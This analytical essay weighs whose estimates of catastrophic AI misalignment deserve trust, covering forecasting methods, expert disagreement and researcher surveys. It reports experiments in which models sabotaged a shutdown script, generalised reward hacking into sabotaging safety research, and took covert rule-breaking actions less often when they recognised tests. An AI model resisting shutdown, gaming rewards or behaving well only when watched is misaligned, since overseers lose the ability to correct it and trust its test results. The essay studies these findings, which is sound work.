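They are pessimistic about estimating existential risks, with the exception of asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as energy rises. If impacts with ten times the energy were always five times rarer, for example, astronomers could extend that pattern to impacts larger than any they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide. Combining the two gives the probability of an impact that large.

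A similar method for AI would need a count of incidents by size and a reason to expect the pattern to continue at larger sizes. The incidents of 2026 begin such a count, but there is no reason to expect a stable pattern. Unlike asteroids, AI systems become more capable every few months, and Carlsmith thinks capable ones might hold back until they can do more damage. A reader commenting on the essay adds that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody will try to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because making systems controllable is part of making them useful. A probability of 1% might therefore mean that the technology is fairly safe, or that it is dangerous but people will probably manage it.

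The premise that AI catastrophe has no reference class is easy to exaggerate, since every event is unique if described in enough detail. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events and say that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They consider AI catastrophe far more unusual than such events, which seems right for the whole question but not for all its parts. For example, there are many precedents for how governments react to industrial accidents, but hardly any for how hard it is to give a highly capable system the intended aims. Carlsmith's overall estimate depends heavily on that difficulty.

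Forecasters also defend putting numbers on things that nobody can calculate. They point out that everyone who discusses AI risk makes claims about probability, and that words like "negligible" make those claims vaguer without making them better justified. Numbers also let people check whether their views are consistent, though not whether they are right. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day. If he would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand after such an attack, his present estimate should be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what he said.

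This reply shows that guesses can be useful, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that such guesses are justified. A stronger objection is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast without a reference class. They also say that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times too high to call techno-optimism, so they have some idea of what an optimist's estimate would be.

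They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to argue for restricting others' freedom. This is a disputable principle about government. Drug regulators, for example, make the manufacturer show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The principle also doesn't help someone who only wants to know what to believe.

### Disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the spread of estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament as evidence. The medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for domain experts, don't show most of the disagreement. A quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12% or higher, and a quarter gave 0.25% or lower. The bottom quarter of superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the chart. The top quarter of AI experts and the bottom quarter of superforecasters therefore differ by a factor of at least 100.

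An argument from this spread could go as follows:

1. Estimates of the same event that differ a hundredfold cannot all be reliable.
2. Well-informed people's estimates of AI catastrophe differ by at least that much.
3. Nobody can tell independently which of them are reliable.
4. So outsiders have no good reason to treat anybody's estimate as reliable.

If a reliable estimate is one within a factor of three of the probability that the evidence best supports, two reliable estimates can differ by at most a factor of nine. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. So whatever the right figure is, at least a quarter of those experts missed it by more than a factor of three.

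Conflicting estimates of the probability of catastrophic misalignment can't all be correct, but one of them may be, and someone may have good reason to trust it. Disagreement therefore shows that nobody is an expert only if nobody can tell which estimates are reliable.

Vague questions explain part of the disagreement elsewhere, but the tournament's participants were all asked about the same outcome by the same date. They spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, and few changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, the estimates partly reflect opinions the participants already held, which is a reason to doubt all of the estimates, though some worldviews may still be more accurate than others.

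Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, treat expert disagreement about the risks as a sign of an immature field. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, compares the field with the Manhattan Project, where they think roughly 100 out of 100 scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe. The three researchers who shared the Turing Award for modern AI are split two to one on the risks, and experts in a mature field don't normally disagree like that about how a machine works.

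A field's immaturity is usually reassuring, they say, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. AI is different because companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding their inner workings. If physicists could grow larger and larger bombs in the same way while still arguing about how the bombs work, they argue, the disagreement would not be comforting.

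They are right that disagreement is not evidence of safety. Their comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker, because their figure is a guess about what physicists would have said. It is also easier to agree on the danger of people deliberately using bombs in a war than on the danger of a machine with the wrong aims. LeCun might well agree that a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous while denying that anyone will build one.

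The field's immaturity is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because if nobody understands AI systems well, that counts against confidence that they will kill everyone as well as confidence that they won't. The two could reply that some predictions need little theory. For example, nobody needs modern chemistry to predict that an alchemist will fail to make gold. But that reply requires a reason to think success is rare among the possible outcomes, and experts disagree about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments supply one. The two advise evaluating the arguments, which raises the question of who is qualified to do that.

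### Too many fields

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, and when medical researchers found otherwise, he accused them of fraud. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "trespasser" for someone like Pauling, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the competence to do so.

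Pauling's mistake is easy to recognise, but the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne thinks that trespassing is also common among careful researchers, because many questions are "hybridized". To answer them, people must combine evidence or skills from several fields. One example is what caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Catastrophic misalignment is at least as mixed, as Carlsmith's six claims show. The resulting argument is:

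1. A reliable answer requires enough evidence and skill in every relevant field.
2. Nobody has that in all the fields relevant to catastrophic misalignment.
3. People who know that they lack it should become less confident, unless they have a good defence.
4. Good defences are rare.
5. So hardly anybody is entitled to a confident answer.

Ballantyne considers three defences of trespassing, all easy to imagine in the AI debate. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as an engineer might say about philosophy. Ballantyne would accept this about astrology, but he warns that outsiders are bad at recognising worthless fields. Another is that evidence from one field settles the question. A theorist might think that a proof about goal-seeking systems makes politics irrelevant, but then it is hard to explain why so many informed people still disagree.

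The remaining defence is that skills transfer, so a good physicist or a good forecaster will also reason well about AI. Ballantyne compares this claim with research in psychology. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learnt how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. But skills usually transfer only to similar problems. When historians and high-school students interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington, specialists in American history did best, other historians came next and the students did worst. People also apply skills where they don't fit. When researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three-quarters gave a number. An adult who treats a future AI system as ordinary software, or as an invading species, may be making the same kind of mistake.

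One person may not need to master every field, because groups can share the work. Ballantyne himself suspects that we must trespass to answer most important questions, and recommends that we never do it alone. He also allows experts to make conditional claims: if another field establishes one thing, then something else follows. Carlsmith's table has this form. Someone could ask machine-learning researchers for their credence in claim 3 and security specialists for theirs in claim 5, then multiply.

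Splitting the question into parts helps, but errors in the parts multiply. If each of Carlsmith's six credences were 1.5 times too high, the product would be about 11 times too high, and his 5% estimate should be less than 0.5%. The parts are also hard to separate. Whether humans could regain control depends on what kind of system escaped and how many copies of it exist, so a security specialist needs to know a good deal about machine learning to assess claim 5. Ballantyne notes the same difficulty in philosophy, where even the narrower questions that specialists turn to can involve several fields.

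Someone must also decide which fields are relevant. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that experts are whoever a community accepts and promotes as experts. Ballantyne treats the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion, and Smith asks why that subject belongs to philosophers. AI catastrophe raises a similar dispute, since alignment researchers may regard it as their subject and sceptics may regard it as a matter for engineers. *Friend or Foe?* adds that some trespassers are reliable sources, and that a purely negative view of trespassing would undermine interdisciplinary fields.

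*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that novices are also trespassing when they use Goldman's tests to choose between experts. They don't have the knowledge needed to judge whether one expert's financial interests are less compromising than another's. Taken strictly, this argument would also count against Yudkowsky and Soares's advice that readers evaluate the arguments for themselves. But readers can investigate a question without becoming confident of the answer, and Ballantyne objects only to the confidence.

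Even if Ballantyne's argument succeeds, it is hard to say what it requires of someone who holds a probability. Someone who firmly believes a claim can respond by believing it less firmly. If Yampolskiy lowers his 99% and LeCun raises his near-zero, both become more modest. But someone at 5% could move in either direction, and 50% is not a natural default for a claim that depends on six other claims being true. Ballantyne leaves open how much confidence a trespasser, someone who judges questions outside their expertise, should lose. For probabilities, the sensible reading is probably that people should give a wider range and be less sure of any figure within it.

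### Three different conclusions

"Nobody is an expert on this" can mean that nobody's estimate is reliable, that nobody's estimate is better than anybody else's, or that nobody's estimate should guide policy. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

| Argument | Nobody is reliable | Nobody is better than anybody else | Nobody's number should guide policy |
|---|---|---|---|
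| Missing feedback | Supports it for intuitive estimates | Supports it only if there are no valid cues at all | Does not support it alone |
| No method | Supports it | Does not support it | Supports it if governments must justify restrictions in a particular way |
| Disagreement | Shows that many people are unreliable | Suggests the opposite | Does not support it alone |
| Too many fields | Supports it for individuals, less clearly for teams | Suggests the opposite | Does not support it alone |

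The case that nobody is reliable on this question is strong. No one has had the practice that builds good intuition about it or has a tested method that could replace intuition, and the estimates differ too much for most of them to be close to the truth. A researcher might still be right, and even have excellent reasons, but outsiders couldn't confirm it from a track record or a calculation.

Even if nobody is an expert on this question, some people's estimates may be better than others. A doctor who meets a disease nobody has seen before is unreliable, but the patient should still ask the doctor before asking a stockbroker. If two people's estimates differ a hundredfold, one will almost certainly be closer to the truth, even if nobody can say which. If the question crosses many fields, some people will know more than others about each part of it. The best evidence that everyone's estimate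 is equally good is Tetlock's finding that specialists forecast no better than newspaper readers. That finding would apply here if forecasters had no reliable evidence to guide them, but tests on AI systems provide evidence about some of the steps that would lead to catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor are inconsistent about whether some people's estimates deserve more trust than others'. They write that the forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Later they say that anyone who trusts the estimates should prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts, because of past research on who predicts well. These statements can't both be quite right, because if a record on other questions is even a slight reason to prefer one group's estimates, that group's hunches are slightly more credible.

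Narayanan and Kapoor's main conclusion is about policy, and it depends on their principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Without that principle, governments might still have reason to use unreliable forecasts if they were the best available. They object to governments using forecasts of AI catastrophe to justify coercion, but they think the forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers.

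A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and if it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk were low enough to accept. Uncertainty about the estimates does not remove the risk. If a government thought that 1% and 0.01% were equally likely to be the right figure, its overall estimate would be about 0.5%, fifty times the lower number. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that nothing justifies weighting the two figures equally, but ignoring the higher one is also unjustified.

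## People who build machine-learning systems

The engineers and researchers who build AI systems are the obvious people to ask first, because they know better than anyone else how training shapes a system's behaviour. They also know how trained systems fail, and which systems can be built and at what price. That knowledge is much more useful for some of Carlsmith's six claims than for others.

### What builders know, claim by claim

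A machine-learning system has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that determine its output. During training, a program runs the system on examples, measures how far the output falls short of a target, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the gap. In the later stages of training a chatbot, the target is usually a reward, such as a human rater's preference for one answer over another. Builders know which data, rewards and amounts of computing power tend to produce which abilities, but they don't write the system's behaviour as rules.

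They also know how training goes wrong. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the course. Builders call this reward hacking and have learnt to expect it.

Builders know more than anyone else about claim 1, that advanced planning systems will become possible and affordable, though mostly about the next few systems. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 when asked in 2022, and by 2047 when asked a year later. By December 2024 the date was 2042, Portfolio reports. Researchers were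 right to revise their dates if systems improved faster than they expected, but a date that moves thirteen years in about one year was never well supported. In 2023, the researchers who were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks gave 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain why the dates for two such similar events are about seventy years apart.

On claim 2, about incentives to build such systems, a company's sales staff may know more than its engineers.

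Claim 3, that it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power, looks like a pure engineering question. Reward hacking shows that a system can learn something other than what its makers intended, but not whether a far more capable system would learn to seek power or would hide this during tests. In 2023, only 20% of researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Developers can inspect a system more closely than users can, but not closely enough to determine its aims.

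Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. About 82% of researchers thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait the median researcher gave less than an even chance. Many builders therefore expect something like reward hacking to continue but doubt it will lead to power-seeking, and no experiment on today's systems can show whether they are right.

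An engineer inside an AI company may have private information about claim 4, such as how often its agents misbehave in tests and whether managers ever delay a release because of it. But the engineer may not work at the least careful company. On claim 5, a builder can say how much hardware an escaped system would need, but not whether governments could find it and switch it off in time. Experience training models doesn't help with claim 6, which is a moral question.

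### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). One question asks respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2016 the median respondent gave 5% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

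The 2023 survey has the best-documented design, though it is now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered $50 for a reply. About 15% of those with working addresses responded. Nearly all respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes, and each also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

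| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

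The median and mean estimates were higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances of every kind, even though the first can't be more probable than the second, which includes it. The same thing happened in 2022, and AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so chance is an unlikely explanation. People often find a specific story more probable than the vaguer event that includes it. Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow. The answers to the question closest to catastrophic misalignment are inconsistent with the others, and it is hard to say which set to correct.

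AI Impacts sent out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of recipients responded, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

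The median on the general question had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median often stays at one round number until a modest share of respondents change their answers, then jumps to the next. Opinion probably moved much less than the doubling suggests.

The fourth survey also came before the incidents of 2026. In it, 34% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The incidents may have changed minds, but some of the difference could come from how the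 questions were worded or who answered them.

Worried researchers may also be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of people who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample, which is good evidence that a few committed campaigners did not produce the result.

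The AI Impacts surveys are weaker evidence about the people who never opened them. In the fourth survey, about 760 of the nearly 20,000 people AI Impacts tried to reach put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. The sample probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. These staff have the most private information about the most capable systems.

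In 2023, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. More thought might have led them to a better answer, but people who are already worried have more reason to think about it. Grace and colleagues mention both explanations but do not choose between them.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and have, as far as they know, no unusual skill at forecasting. They also note that the answers vary widely and change with the wording. In one study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues still think that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, and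 that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that most researchers share, such as a habit of answering 5% or 10% for anything that seems unlikely but possible.

Researchers who give high estimates also don't necessarily see AI takeover as their main worry. In the fourth survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

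### Are unworried builders uninformed?

One explanation for the range of opinion is that builders who aren't worried have never studied the arguments. To test this, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents said how well they knew various terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. A robot that fetches coffee and a program that trades shares would both fail at their tasks if someone switched them off. Carlsmith's argument that power helps with almost any objective is a version of this idea, but 63% of respondents had never heard the term or had only heard of it. Another term was "scalable oversight", the supervision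 of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but a correlation this small is weak evidence for that.

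Safety researchers may also account for a good part of the correlation. They made up about 9% of respondents, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. Their average answers are all consistent with there being only seven of them. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, compared with 3.27 for academics. If those seven were also about two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, that alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.16. A group this small also provides almost no evidence of what safety researchers in general believe.

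The study included an experiment on whether learning the arguments changes minds. Field randomly assigned each person one of four readings. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was a Wired article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to show a clear effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large effect. Reading a short extract is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity with a subject.

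Vocabulary is an imperfect test of understanding. About 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for fitting a system to its training data, which many of them presumably do at work. And 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, but far fewer knew the term for the argument behind that prediction.

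### Developers and security experts

Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that most AI researchers are experts in a branch such as computer vision, and that this doesn't make them experts in AI safety, just as "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

The comparison with software holds in one respect. A developer mainly tries to make a program work for people who use it as intended, while a security specialist looks for the unusual input that breaks it. Similarly, an engineer who improves a chatbot's average score has little practice considering what it would do in the rare situation where misbehaving would benefit it.

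But security specialists can prove their skill by breaking into a system, and its developers can't dispute the result. Nobody can demonstrate expertise in catastrophic misalignment that way, so the comparison gives a reason to doubt builders without identifying anyone more qualified. The comparison with cement is weaker still, because a person can decide where to put an emergency exit without knowing how concrete sets. If an AI system acquires the wrong aims, it does so through training, so anyone estimating how likely that is has to understand training.

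Yampolskiy describes sceptics as people who doubt the scientific consensus of the AI safety community. If most people in that community joined because they were worried, their agreement is partly a selection effect.

The opposite view is that the people who know the systems best should be believed when they aren't worried. AI Impacts accepts a version of this view, saying the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if nobody who worked in AI were worried about existential risk. Field's data also support it a little, because the more worried respondents were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts.

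Carlsmith's argument supports this view more strongly than Yampolskiy allows. Carlsmith's six claims must all be true for the catastrophe he describes to happen, so a sceptic needs to be right about only one. Suppose a builder has excellent reasons to put the chance that the systems in claim 1 will be feasible by 2070 at 5%, instead of Carlsmith's 65%. Even if the builder accepts all of Carlsmith's other figures, the probability of catastrophe falls from about 5% to 0.4%. The builder needs no knowledge of governments or ethics to reach that estimate.

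Most builders don't seem to hold that view, however. The researchers in the fourth survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, and Carlsmith's argument only requires systems that outperform the best people at some powerful tasks. So a builder who isn't worried must usually doubt a later claim, where engineering knowledge helps less. For example, someone who expects to be able to turn off a misbehaving system is making a prediction about claim 5. An unworried builder's opinion deserves more weight if it is based on something people learn by building systems.

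### Interests, and three equal credentials

Builders' interests, like Hubinger's, could lead them to understate or overstate the danger. Yampolskiy compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and warns that developers may play down dangers that might bring regulation. But a company also promotes its product when it calls it dangerously powerful.

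Some builders acknowledge their own conflict of interest. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. The interviewees are not a representative sample, because Palisade found them through its own contacts and safety staff are over-represented.

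NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because of the danger of AI, and said that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Giving up a job is good evidence that someone is sincere, because people rarely do so over a belief they don't hold, but it is much weaker evidence that the belief is true.

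In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of the danger, 5%. This is rough evidence that working in industry does not lead researchers to play it down. Commercial interests could still affect estimates at the leading AI companies, whose staff may hold very valuable shares.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are a better test of what machine-learning expertise can settle. They shared a Turing Award, so it is hard to claim that any of them understands the technology less than the others. According to NDTV, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. Bengio also argues that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun's estimate of the risk is near zero.

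Their employers don't explain the disagreement well. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which has an interest in reassuring the public, but Hinton spent a decade at Google before he left in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Bengio now leads a non-profit that works on safe AI, which gives him an interest in the public taking the risks seriously, but he was worried about them before he founded it.

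The two-to-one split among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun is also weak evidence, because they did not learn about neural networks independently. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, and Bengio and LeCun worked together at Bell Labs.

Two builders who agree completely on the engineering can still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of ten. This would happen if they had the same credences for Carlsmith's claims 1, 2 and 6, but one gave just over twice the other's credence to each of claims 3, 4 and 5. Claims 4 and 5 are largely about how people and governments behave, and winning a Turing Award isn't evidence that someone can predict that.

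## People who study AI alignment

Most of the claims that unworried builders doubt are ones that engineering knowledge does little to settle. One is Carlsmith's claim 3, that systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than systems that do. Alignment researchers study that claim for a living. Many of them have the same training as other machine-learning researchers and work at the same companies. They also know the arguments about how a system could acquire unintended aims, and they run experiments to look for warning signs in real models.

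### Arguments about unintended aims

The boat that circled in a lagoon had a badly chosen reward, but a system can also learn the wrong thing from the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game, and during training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same score throughout training, so nobody could have used the score to tell which of the two the agent had learnt.

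A more capable system's aims are harder to judge, because it may be behaving well only to avoid being caught. A system with the wrong aims would then be nearly as likely to behave well as one with the right aims, so good behaviour is very weak evidence of the right aims.

These arguments show that unintended aims are possible and that ordinary testing could miss them. They don't show how often training produces such aims, so anyone who puts a number on claim 3 has to guess that rate. Still, an estimate made without knowing these arguments leaves out something important, and Field's survey suggests that many AI researchers have never come across them.

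### Experiments on present models

Three experiments from 2025 tested whether AI models resist shutdown, exploit rewards and deceive people, as the arguments predict they will. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the experiments still illustrate what this kind of evidence can and can't settle.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could find and edit the shutdown script. In Palisade's first runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 attempts. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Sabotage rates in later tests depended heavily on the model and the wording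 of the prompt, and reached 97% in the worst case.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused because they had been told both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When the two researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing the shutdown took priority, it complied every time. Google has an interest in that result, but other researchers can repeat the test.

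Their explanation is probably right for that model, but it is only partly reassuring. A model that disables a script so it can finish its maths has the same reason to resist shutdown as the coffee-fetching robot, and neither needs to fear death. The experiment can't show whether clear instructions will still work on systems that pursue long projects, where people may not have foreseen the conflict and written an instruction for it.

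MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program stop early and report success. They then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic uses, in which those tricks worked. The model learnt to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code for a research project on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

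One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model learns something general about what kind of system it is when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission.

People who worry about misalignment and people who are optimistic can both cite this result. It shows that a small flaw in training can change a system's behaviour in situations very different from the one where the flaw occurred, and that researchers can find such an effect and largely remove it with one sentence. The researchers knew which tricks worked because they had supplied them, but with far more capable systems, a lot depends on whether developers can still recognise cheating.

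The experiment on deception is the most relevant to claim 3. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained models to consult written principles against deception before acting. Across more than 180 test situations unlike those in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

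But the models often wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those remarks and rarer when they inserted them, so part of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it notices a test, and it notices 90% of them. A measured rate of 0.4% would then mean a rate of 4% when it thinks it isn't being tested. If it noticed 99% of tests, that rate would be 40%.

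More capable systems will probably be better at recognising when they are being tested, so the same test result could become less informative over time. Unless researchers find a way to read a system's aims directly, this evidence may be weakest for the most capable systems, which matter most to the risk of catastrophe.

All three experiments used situations that researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often systems misbehave in ordinary use. The results are more useful as feedback on the arguments. Alignment theorists predicted years in advance that systems pursuing goals would exploit their rewards and resist shutdown, and systems now sometimes do both. But some older writing also described machines that followed instructions so literally that the results were disastrous, and language models are fairly good at working out what people mean.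 The field's record of predictions is therefore mixed, and it concerns what systems do, not whether humans would lose control of them.

### What the group estimates

Specialists in AI risk have tended to give higher estimates than other AI researchers since the first surveys. Between 2012 and 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed about 550 people with some claim to expertise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at about 7%. According to the same post, people who found the subject silly may not have replied.

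Two surveys of these specialists came out in 2021. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 answered. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed about 117 people in May 2021, and 44 answered. His respondents came from places such as OpenAI, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

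| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger | The future is drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |

Bensinger's question covered a narrower set of causes than the other survey's, but its median answer was three times as high. The wording of the outcomes explains some of this, since the future can fall drastically short of what it could have been without anything that sounds like a catastrophe. The other survey also offered a fixed list of answers, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led people to give lower estimates.

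The two samples differed too. In Bensinger's survey, five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The median answer in his survey was 70% among the MIRI employees and 26% among people who named another employer. Individual answers to Bensinger's question ranged from 2% to 96%. A handful of invitations can therefore considerably change a survey's estimate of what alignment researchers think.

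Respondents to the earlier survey also reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). They also disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen. When asked to assume that one had occurred, they gave each of the five listed scenarios a median probability between 10% and 12.5%, and gave "other scenarios" 20%.

The largest recent study of specialists is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Alexander Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and rated only the kinds of risk in which they claimed expertise. Of these participants, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment.

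On average, they gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions, and a 9% chance if they took practical and cost-effective ones. These numbers aren't comparable to those in the table, because the study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe and defined misalignment to include any AI system that acts against human goals or values. For example, thousands of badly behaved business agents could do $100 billion of damage, enough to count as catastrophic, without threatening anyone's control over AI.

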